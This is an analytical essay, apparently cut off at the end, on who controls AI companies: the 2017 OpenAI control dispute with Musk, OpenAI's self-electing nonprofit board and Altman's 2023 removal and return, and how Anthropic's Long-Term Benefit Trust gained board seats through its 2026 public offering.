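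Their main objection was that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it was extremely important to him. As evidence, they noted that he insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. They expected him to keep control as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended now. Musk had apparently argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that once the company was close to AGI, it would matter more than any individual, so threatening to quit would give them little power.

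Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman added that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" at DeepMind. They saw no sense in building a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself if another structure could avoid it. I think this is the right way to judge a charter, whatever one's opinion of Musk.

The letter addressed Altman as well as Musk. Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment during the talks, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that they had not pushed on control themselves because they were thinking about financial returns two or three years away.

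Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would no longer fund OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "providing free funding for you to create a startup". He could apply this pressure without a board majority. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors that Musk had used his promises of funding to bully the founding members, and had stopped donations of $5 million a quarter in the middle of the talks.

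In his testimony, Musk blamed his co-founders' desire to "get rich". He said a for-profit company could support the nonprofit but must not become the main thing, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026). The founders' admission about financial returns partly supports his account. His account is harder to reconcile with his demand for a majority stake in the for-profit, or with the public benefit corporation that his wealth manager registered for that purpose on September 15, 2017.

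The dispute then moved to the nonprofit's own board. *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI's later account, says that in October 2017 Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever what Musk wanted from them as a commitment to the nonprofit: two more board seats, a promise not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit colleagues away. It says the two men considered these terms but never accepted them. Brockman's notes from November 6 are stronger evidence of what they wanted. His first choice was still a for-profit with an "appropriate control structure", and his second was a well-funded nonprofit.

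Zilis testified that the founders discussed many ideas but the four never all agreed on any of them, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk left the board in February 2018, while OpenAI was still a nonprofit.

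## OpenAI until 2023: a nonprofit board with no seats for investors

OpenAI's founders turned down Musk's 2017 plan for a for-profit company in which he would have chosen four of seven directors, but they still needed billions of dollars for computing power. In March 2019 they kept the nonprofit and created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under it. Investors could buy a share of the profits but got no vote on who sat on the board.

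### A board that elected itself

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator, includes the nonprofit's early bylaws. The nonprofit had no stockholders because it had no stock, and its directors were its only voting members. They alone could elect and remove directors, set the size of the board and rewrite the bylaws. A majority could remove a director by signing a written consent, without giving a reason, holding a meeting or notifying the other directors. These bylaws limited the board to seven people, but it had eight by 2019, so the directors had apparently changed the rules by then.

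Fan and Nguyen explain that the nonprofit controlled the for-profit through a wholly owned management company. OpenAI (2019) called the new for-profit a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own anything above that. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

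Another rule allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes in the for-profit at one time. When investors' interests might conflict with the mission, as in a decision about payouts, only directors without stakes could vote. Employment did not count as a stake, so an executive who held none counted toward the disinterested majority. Altman held no direct equity.

Microsoft elected no directors, although it had the most reason to want a seat. It invested about $13 billion, much of it as computing rather than cash, and was entitled to as much as half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered part of its investment. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return, according to GeekWire. The nonprofit's board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had built AGI, and Microsoft's license would not cover technology from that point on.

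In March 2019, the board had three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders. The outsiders included Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined in 2021. Other outsiders left over the next few years, often citing conflicts of interest, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. The investor Reid Hoffman, for example, left in March 2023 because companies his venture firm had backed might be using OpenAI's software. The three employees stayed, so by November 2023 they held half of the six seats.

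| Date | Executives | Outsiders | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Early November 2023 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| After the removals of November 17 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| End of November 2023 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2024 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

An even split between executives and outsiders is awkward on a board that elects its own members. If each group voted together, neither could add or remove directors alone, but either could do both by winning over one member of the other group.

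### Four votes out of six

The outsiders won over Sutskever. He later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had also told directors of her doubts, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* dates the vote to November 16.

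The board announced Altman's removal the next day, Friday, November 17, 2023. D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever supported it, the minimum majority on the six-member board. If Sutskever had sided with Altman and Brockman, the vote would have tied and Altman would have kept his job. The four also took Brockman off the board and made Murati interim chief executive. OpenAI accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public did.

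No investor or employee had the legal power to overturn this decision. The board now had four members, so reversing it would take three votes if all of them voted. Sutskever soon regretted his vote, but the other three members outnumbered him. Even if D'Angelo had joined him, the vote would have been tied, so Altman could not return unless Toner or McCauley agreed or resigned.

### How people without seats reversed it

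The directors first met resistance from the people they needed to run the company. Brockman quit within hours of Altman's firing, and three senior researchers followed. Murati and other executives said they would quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors were reluctant to explain. Murati, whom they had just promoted, then worked to bring Altman back.

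Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares in a deal, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. Heeter and Clark report in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the buyers had planned to take up to $1 billion of stock. If current staff had sold all of it, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. Some of the stock belonged to other holders, so the actual average would have been lower, but the money was still a strong reason to want the old management back.

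On Sunday night the board rejected Altman's return and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft had declared its commitment to "Mira and the team" on Friday, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the board's decision by announcing that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team, with the resources they needed (Microsoft, 2023). This was probably the decisive move, because it let employees leave together and carry on with similar work. Before the offer, anyone who left would have had to find a new job and give up OpenAI's computers.

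On Monday, employees demanded in a letter that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", that every current director then resign, and that Altman and Brockman return. The signatories, who included Sutskever, said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees. More than 500 of about 700 employees signed at first. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

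Investors also applied pressure. Some venture firms were exploring legal action, and Fortune (2023) reported that one of them was understood to have helped draft the letter. That claim comes from a single reporter and would not by itself explain the 747 signatures. The investors had their own reason to hurry, because their stakes in OpenAI might become worthless if Altman's team went to Microsoft. Customers were also approaching OpenAI's competitors.

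Shear, the second interim chief executive, then threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Plans for the share sale resumed the next day.

### Whom each side would accept

The new board had three members: Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Both sides made concessions. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed, although the employees had wanted all the directors to leave. Altman got his job back without his board seat and accepted an investigation into the events.

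Text messages that became evidence at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit show that Altman consulted Microsoft closely about new directors, although it had no formal say. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* takes its title from the reaction of Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. On the evening of November 21, Altman proposed the three who eventually served. Smith considered Summers too "mercurial" and risky. Altman was also unhappy with the arrangement, but wrote that he wanted to save the company and asked whether Microsoft could "live with it". Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

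Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. The old directors still had to approve any deal, and Summers joined despite Smith's objection. But Altman was asking a major investor to comment on the people who would supervise him, an odd way to fill the board of a nonprofit meant to resist investors. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's candidates had a safety background, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem.

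Nadella's influence lasted beyond that week. He had suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and she joined the board in March 2024 with two other outsiders and Altman.

### Microsoft's observer

Microsoft considered asking for a full seat during the talks, according to Holmes and Clark in *Microsoft Eyes Seat on OpenAI's Revamped Board*. It settled for a non-voting observer, which OpenAI announced on November 29, 2023. The Decoder's *Microsoft's billions can't buy a voting seat on new OpenAI board* notes that Microsoft previously had no view into the board. Nadella had complained during the crisis that "surprises are bad", as Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*. An observer could not stop another dismissal but might learn of it earlier.

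Microsoft gave up its observer role on OpenAI's board in July 2024, after a little over seven months, amid growing scrutiny from antitrust regulators. It lost some access to information but kept all the leverage it had used in November 2023, which came from its money, its computers and its ability to hire OpenAI's staff.

### What the outside review found

Taylor and Summers oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The board had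 acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning the main people affected and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

OpenAI did not publish the full report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). The two directors in charge of the investigation had taken their seats under the deal that brought Altman back, so they were hardly neutral about whether that deal was wise. Still, the summary includes findings that favor the old board, such as that its public statement was accurate.

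The finding about safety does not rule out that the directors fired Altman over trust with safety in mind. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified in 2026 that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, and that the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. A board that cannot believe its chief executive cannot judge whether a model is safe to release, even if their dispute is not about a particular model.

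### Was the board's power real?

In June 2023, Altman told an interviewer that the board could fire him and that this was important. After his return, the philosopher Toby Ord replied that "it turns out that they couldn't" (quoted in Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). Fan and Nguyen similarly argue that investors and employees forced the board to reinstate Altman, which showed that business pressure could override the board's authority.

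There are good reasons to accept this view. The directors could dismiss an executive but could not make anyone work for the replacement. They could also have let OpenAI collapse, and according to the employees' letter they had told executives that this "would be consistent with the mission". Microsoft's offer made that threat nearly useless. If the directors had refused to back down, a similar team would have built similar technology inside a company where the nonprofit had no power.

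Other critics blame the directors more than the structure. Nadella called their handling of the affair "amateur city", and WilmerHale's findings about haste support him to some extent. Murati shared some of the directors' doubts about Altman, and testified in 2026 that he had at times been deceptive, yet she signed the letter against them. If the board had explained itself to her and other executives before acting, it might have kept a few of them on its side. It is much less clear that an explanation would have persuaded hundreds of people who were about to sell their shares.

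A more favorable reading, that the structure worked and the directors chose to settle, is legally correct but overstates how free their choice was. They kept legal control until they agreed to give it up. In return, they got an investigation, a continuing seat for D'Angelo, and a board without Altman or Brockman, though Altman rejoined it less than four months later. The nonprofit stayed in charge, and investors still elected no directors. Altman publicly thanked D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner for working toward the solution.

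The most plausible account combines the first two explanations. The majority could remove a chief executive in a day, but keeping him out required the cooperation of people the board did not control, and the directors had done little to secure it. The nonprofit kept formal control when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) concluded that a future board could in theory fire Altman again, but that he had made this extremely unlikely.

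## Anthropic from 2023 to 2026: a trust that gains seats in stages

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave investors a seat on its board. It also gave its mission body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to elect directors, and increased the number in stages. The Trust could elect one of five directors at first, and three by November 2024. But its appointees did not form a majority until April 2026, and they lost it 38 days later when one of them resigned.

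### The charter change of 2023

According to Anthropic, the plan behind the Trust was already in the company's 2021 investment documents, which provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. The company then reworked the legal design and looked for suitable people. In May 2023, at the close of its Series C financing round, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. Class T lets the Trust elect and remove a set number of directors and gives it advance notice of certain major decisions. At the same time, Anthropic created a board seat for a director elected by Series C and later investors.

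The Trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five: Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; and three charity executives, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah, who became chair. The trustees elect their own successors but, according to Morley and colleagues, must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

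Anthropic's trustees choose their own members, as OpenAI's old nonprofit board did, but they do not govern the company themselves. They pick directors, who serve alongside others chosen by the stockholders. Trustees may ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, which should help them judge how their directors are doing. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

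### When each seat fell due

In its first announcement, Anthropic promised the Trust a board majority within four years but gave no dates for the intermediate steps. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes a press report that the Trust then elected one of five directors and would elect two from July 2024 and three from November.

The charter set the last step for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The source for this is a reader who quoted the clause under Stein-Perlman's follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The step took effect in November 2024, so the board must have made that determination around March 2024, the month Amazon added $2.75 billion to its investment. Fundraising therefore brought the Trust's majority forward by two and a half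 years from the 2027 date.

Each new round of financing at a startup tends to move control toward investors, but at Anthropic, raising money from investors moved control toward a trust that had invested nothing.

Before the Trust appointed anyone, the board had four members: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy; and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' director. In the final stage of the five-seat plan, the Trust would elect three directors, and the holders of voting preferred stock and of voting common stock would elect one each. Stein-Perlman understood that the Trust would fill the empty fifth seat first and later take over the seats of Muehlhauser and Daniela Amodei.

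Anthropic gave two reasons for giving the Trust its board seats in stages. It regarded the Trust as an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes. It also thought a young company works best with simple governance and few parties to consult, but needs stronger checks as it matures and affects more outsiders.

The first reason is more convincing. If the trustees had turned out to be careless or hard to work with, they could have done little damage with one seat. The second assumes that a company's important choices come late, but Anthropic took billions of dollars from Amazon before the Trust had a right to a majority. Commitments of that size can limit what a later board can do.

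### The seats on paper and the people in them

The table shows how many seats the Trust had a right to fill and how many directors it had appointed. It counts Chris Liddell as a Trust appointee, for reasons given below.

| Date | Event | Trust's entitlement | Trust's appointees | Directors in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | First appointment due | 1 of 5 | 0 | 4 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins, Muehlhauser leaves | 1 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
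| July 2024 | Second seat due | 2 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| November 2024 | Third seat due | 3 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 | 5 |
| February 2026 | Liddell joins | 4 of 7 | 3 | 6 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 | 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 4 of 7 | 3 | 6 |

The board seems to have grown to seven seats in February 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, writes that the Trust has had the right to fill four of the seven seats since then. The appointments fit that date. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, he became the sixth director, one more than a five-seat board could hold. Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, took the seventh seat on April 14. Anthropic then announced that Trust-appointed directors made up a majority.

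That announcement left it unclear who the Trust's fourth director was. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan were the other three, and Anthropic had not said who appointed Liddell. Stein-Perlman guessed that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei. He believed that her seat had passed to the Trust in November 2024 and that the Trust had never replaced her, though he knew of no clear source for this.

Liddell is the more likely Trust appointee. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reads the later charter as giving common stockholders two seats, which the Amodeis hold, and infers by elimination that Liddell holds a Trust seat. Both accounts could be right for different periods. Daniela Amodei may have held a Trust seat when the board had five members and a common stockholders' seat once it had seven. If so, the Trust could lawfully have replaced one of the company's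 founders on the board for more than a year.

### Was the Trust too slow?

Vox had reported that the Trust would elect a fifth director in autumn 2023, according to AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's newsletter, but Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, did not join until May 2024. The board did not grow, because Muehlhauser stepped down at the same time. A longer delay followed, as the Trust's appointees became a majority 17 months after it gained the right to choose one.

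Stein-Perlman, the main public critic, suspected that the first appointment was late and wanted Anthropic to publish the milestones. His view softened somewhat once the dates for July and November 2024 came out. He called them encouraging and no longer minded about the milestones. Other readers wondered whether Anthropic had announced Kreps's appointment in response to his criticism, but he thought the timing was probably a coincidence or the result of pressure inside the company.

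Anthropic's reasons for phasing in control explain why the Trust's rights grew slowly, but not why seats stayed empty after the Trust could fill them. The Trust may have been slow to fill them because it was short of trustees itself. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. That left three trustees, all of whom ran other organizations.

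The trustees' right to elect directors may have made the chief executive listen to them even while they left it unused, because he knew they could add directors if they became unhappy. But the threat works only if the trustees can act faster than the board. Finding two good directors takes months, while a board can approve a contract or a model release in an afternoon. If the trustees wait for a crisis before recruiting, they may not have a majority until after the board has made the decision they wanted to influence.

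Critics have also objected to the Trust's choice of directors. Stein-Perlman worried in 2024 that both AI safety experts had left the Trust and that it was appointing directors from other fields. The later appointments did little to address this, since Hastings is known for co-founding Netflix and Narasimhan for running a drug company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Anthropic argued that Narasimhan's career in one of the most heavily regulated industries was relevant. It has a point, because a drug company's chief executive has experience holding back a profitable product until tests show that it is safe, but he is less likely than an AI safety expert to notice when a test of an AI model is poor.

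The Trust's membership has kept changing. By early 2026 Shah was the only original trustee left. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January (Anthropic, 2026) and left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs's arrival in October still left one of the five places open. Trustees cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, but they can go on to a senior job there, as Cuéllar did. Nobody has suggested that he went easy on the company, but a rule that trustees must wait a year or two before joining it would remove the doubt.

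### The investors' director and the 61% rule

For a time, the charter gave the investors' director power beyond a single vote. Under the March 2025 version, certain decisions could require the approval of either that director or at least 61% of the directors then serving. Anthropic apparently added this rule after 2023. The decisions were listed in a separate agreement with investors, which Anthropic had not published.

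On a full board of five, 61% is 3.05 directors, so four had to agree. The Trust's three directors would have made up exactly 60%, so for any decision on the list they would have needed the support of either the investors' director or the common stockholders' director. The drafters very likely chose 61% deliberately. The rule did not give investors a full veto, because the other four directors could have acted without the investors' director.

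How much this weakened the Trust depends on what was on the list. Venture investors commonly ask for a say in issuing new shares or selling the company, and a list like that would rarely have affected safety. If the list included replacing the chief executive, the Trust's three directors could not have dismissed him on their own the way four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman in 2023.

The rule was gone by the time Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026. According to loops, the investors' director kept one special role in the charter. If Anthropic issues certain kinds of new stock without that director's approval, such as stock for a new employee option plan, provisions that protect existing investors against dilution take effect. The private agreement with investors probably still gives the director other powers. The same amendment also turned the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares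 into one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes this as a reverse split on September 17. The Trust's power did not change, because Class T's right to elect directors does not depend on the number of shares.

### Could stockholders abolish the Trust?

Stein-Perlman's most serious charge in 2024 was that the Trust might be powerless no matter how many seats it had. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it had not said how large. The trustees might therefore avoid upsetting stockholders even if nobody ever held a vote. His further argument, that Anthropic would have published the details if they had looked good, is weaker than it sounds because private companies keep most of their contracts private out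 of habit and caution.

He then obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds. Changing the Trust's rights in the charter required approval from 75% of the board and from stockholders, voting either in three separate groups or with all the voting stock together. The requirements rose in November 2025, a year after the Trust's final stage.

| Who must approve | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
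|---|---|---|
| *Separate votes:* founders' voting common stock | majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, from the 2021 round | majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | majority | 75% |
| *Or a single vote:* all voting stock except Class T | 75% | 85% |
| *In either case:* the board | 75% | 75% |

Separate votes could not succeed without the founders' stock, and neither could the single vote as long as the founders held more than 15% of the voting shares. The founders also needed the preferred stockholders, so they could not act alone. The Trust was therefore fairly safe if founders and investors disagreed about it, but in much more danger if they agreed. At OpenAI in November 2023, executives, staff and investors were all on the same side.

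Stein-Perlman had also worried that Amazon and Google might supply most of a supermajority. Brian Israel, an Anthropic lawyer, answered that neither company held voting shares, so neither could elect directors or count toward the threshold. This was a good answer to that worry, but excluding nonvoting stock also means that fewer people need to agree. If a third of all stock had no vote, 85% of the voting stock would be about 57% of the company. After looking further into who held which shares, Stein-Perlman tentatively called the threshold "super reasonable".

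The board's 75% requirement protected the Trust only if the Trust filled its seats. On a five-member board with three Trust directors, 75% meant four votes, so at least two of the Trust's directors had to agree. But between November 2024 and May 2025, the board had four members, and the Trust had appointed only Kreps. If the rule counted directors in office, the other three could have met it without him. The stockholders' thresholds were also at their lower level in those months. Leaving seats empty made the Trust easier to weaken, though nobody is known to have tried, and the trustees could have defended it by making appointments.

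In October 2026 loops read the amended charter and found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. Class T could become ordinary stock only with the consent of both the Trust and a supermajority of several other classes. This reading and Stein-Perlman's from 2024 mostly answer different questions, though they seem to conflict. Stein-Perlman had set out the votes needed to rewrite the charter, while loops asked whether stockholders could remove the Trust under the charter as it stood. In a 2024 footnote, Stein-Perlman had also described a similar protection, writing that Class T appeared to last until the Trust chose to convert it and that Anthropic could not disempower the Trust in the meantime. He thought this reading "seems crazy" and set it aside.

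The Trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so under Delaware's rule on class consent, even 85% of the other voting stock might not be enough without the Trust's vote.

Yet Anthropic and its lawyers both wrote that a supermajority could act without the trustees' agreement. The most likely explanation is that the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trustees, requires them to give way once stockholders reach the threshold. loops also concludes that the mechanism must lie outside the charter. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter and the trust agreement have the same amendment process, so the 2024 thresholds are probably a fair guide to what the agreement required then.

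The trust agreement and a voting agreement to which the Trust appears to be a party were both still unpublished in early October 2026. loops raises the possibility that the voting agreement limits whom the Trust may appoint. Outsiders could check how many seats the Trust had, but without these texts they could not check how freely it could fill them.

Stein-Perlman also worried about a clause letting the company and some long-term stockholders enforce the trust agreement. Someone he consulted said this was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, but he had not verified that. His complaint was about secrecy, and it was still valid in October 2026. He never argued that the Trust should be protected from all outside intervention. Somebody may need to step in if trustees stop doing their job or abuse their position, and a high threshold for stockholders is a reasonable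 way to allow for that.

### One empty seat

Kreps resigned on May 22, 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The Trust had not replaced him by October 7. The six remaining directors were the two Amodeis, Razavi and three Trust directors. Under the charter, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could decide a three-to-three vote.

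With all seven seats filled, the Trust's four directors could pass any ordinary motion by voting together, so the Trust scored 1 on the voting index. The table shows how its score changed, treating the Amodeis as one bloc.

| Board | Trust's index | Amodeis' index | Investors' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats of 4, 2 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seats of 3, 2 and 1, if tied motions failed | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
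| Seats of 3, 2 and 1, with the chief executive breaking ties | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The vacancy alone would have reduced the Trust's index to two thirds, because its three directors could still have blocked any proposal. The tie-break removed that blocking power. If the Trust's directors wanted to delay a model and the Amodeis and Razavi wanted to release it, the vote would be three to three, and Dario Amodei's extra vote would decide it in favor of release. Any two of the three blocs could now outvote the third, so each had an index of one third.

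In a vote on dismissing Dario Amodei, he would presumably have a conflict of interest and lose his tie-break. The motion would fail at three to three if he still cast his ordinary vote, but the Trust's directors would win three to two if he did not vote.

One vacancy matters less under the 75% rule for charter changes. If that rule survived the September 2026 amendment, a six-member board would need five votes to change the charter, including at least two from the Trust's directors. The empty seat therefore threatened the Trust's influence over ordinary decisions much more than it threatened the Trust's existence.

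Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, says that the Trust's directors will be a majority of the board's "authorized members". Under that wording, the Trust is entitled to four of the seven seats, even if some are vacant. The trustees can restore their working majority by electing one person, without the founders' or investors' votes.

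## Anthropic as a public company: the trust, the founders and the shareholders

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, in an offering that closed on November 20. The buyers have a claim on the company's profits but almost no say in who runs it. The Trust kept its right to elect a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders now hold a single share that normally lets them choose the other directors.

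In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its leaders extra votes for the first time, to help protect them from outside shareholders. The company then asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

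### Five classes of common stock

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, describes five classes of common stock. Classes A and N have economic rights, meaning a claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale, while Classes E, F and T have only voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, the co-founders and other earlier owners | General matters, including three directors, with 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
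| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, including three directors, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Election and removal of four directors | No |

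The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote however much stock Anthropic sells, because its number of votes adjusts as new shares are issued. If there are 10 billion Class A shares, it carries about 10.04 billion votes, and if Anthropic issues another billion, it carries about 11.04 billion. Ordinary supervoting shares have a fixed number of votes each, such as ten, so their percentage of the vote falls whenever a company sells new voting stock.

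The founders' combined voting share stays at 50.1% however little of the company they own. Each co-founder had about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, so the seven together owned roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. If they all do so, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still decide most shareholder votes.

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds another 5% or so, through 846.8 million Class N shares worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Because Class N has no general vote, the gift did not create another voting bloc in board elections.

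### Four seats for the Trust and three for the general vote

According to Zinner, who worked from the final prospectus, the Trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general vote elects three. If every Class A holder outside the founder group opposed the founders' candidates, the founders would still win by at least 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the election of directors "regardless of how they vote".

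Venture investors lost a seat in this change, and it has in effect passed to the founders. Preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, whom Palazzolo still listed on the board in May 2026. Companies normally convert preferred stock into common stock when they go public, and none of Anthropic's seven seats is now reserved for a separate class of investors. Razavi or another investor can still serve, but would normally need the founders' support.

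This makes the Trust's fourth seat more important. If it is empty, the board has three Trust directors and three who all owe their seats to the founders. Before the offering, one of the three non-Trust directors answered to investors. If Anthropic kept the chief executive's tie-break from its private charter, a vacancy would give the founders' side control of the board until the Trust filled the seat.

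Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. If the founders or the directors they elect give that approval, the seat works much like that of a jointly chosen independent director at a startup. The table shows the voting index for each possible approver, treating the founders' three directors as one bloc.

| How the Trust's fourth seat works | Trust's index | Founders' index | Fourth director's index |
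|---|---|---|---|
| The Trust fills it freely | 1 | 0 | part of the Trust's bloc |
| The founders must also approve, and the director is neutral | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The seat is empty and tied motions fail | 1/2 | 1/2 | no director |
| The seat is empty and the chief executive breaks ties | 0 | 1 | no director |

If the founders held the power to approve the Trust's candidates, they could benefit from rejecting all of them, because an empty seat would serve them better than a neutral director. The Trust would then be entitled to a majority of seats but would need the founders' cooperation to fill them. If someone independent of the founders holds that power, the approval requirement limits the Trust much less.

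### How Amazon and Google came to own shares without votes

After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, not counting the underwriters' extra shares. Together they owned about 28% of the company, but their Class N shares could not elect any directors.

This goes back to their earlier investments. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* shows that the private company already had a class of non-voting preferred stock. Amazon also held debt that converted into shares when Anthropic went public. Google bought about $10 billion of new Class N stock in a private sale alongside the offering. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners also bought Class N stock in that sale, which raised $26 billion in all.

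Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon's stake has a 12% cap. The final prospectus lists Amazon's stake as 14.6%, so the cap probably applies to a narrower measure than all of Anthropic's stock.

Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so if Amazon sold its stake on the market, the new owners could vote. They would share the same 49.9% with every other Class A holder, and the founders' position would not change.

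Amazon and Google have other ways to influence the company. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Its purchase in the private sale counted toward financing it had already promised, cutting the amount still available from $20 billion to $10 billion. Zinner points out that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, although there is no evidence that a supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. Even without a threat, funding that depends on revenue gives executives a reason not to delay a profitable model.

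### How seven founders vote one share

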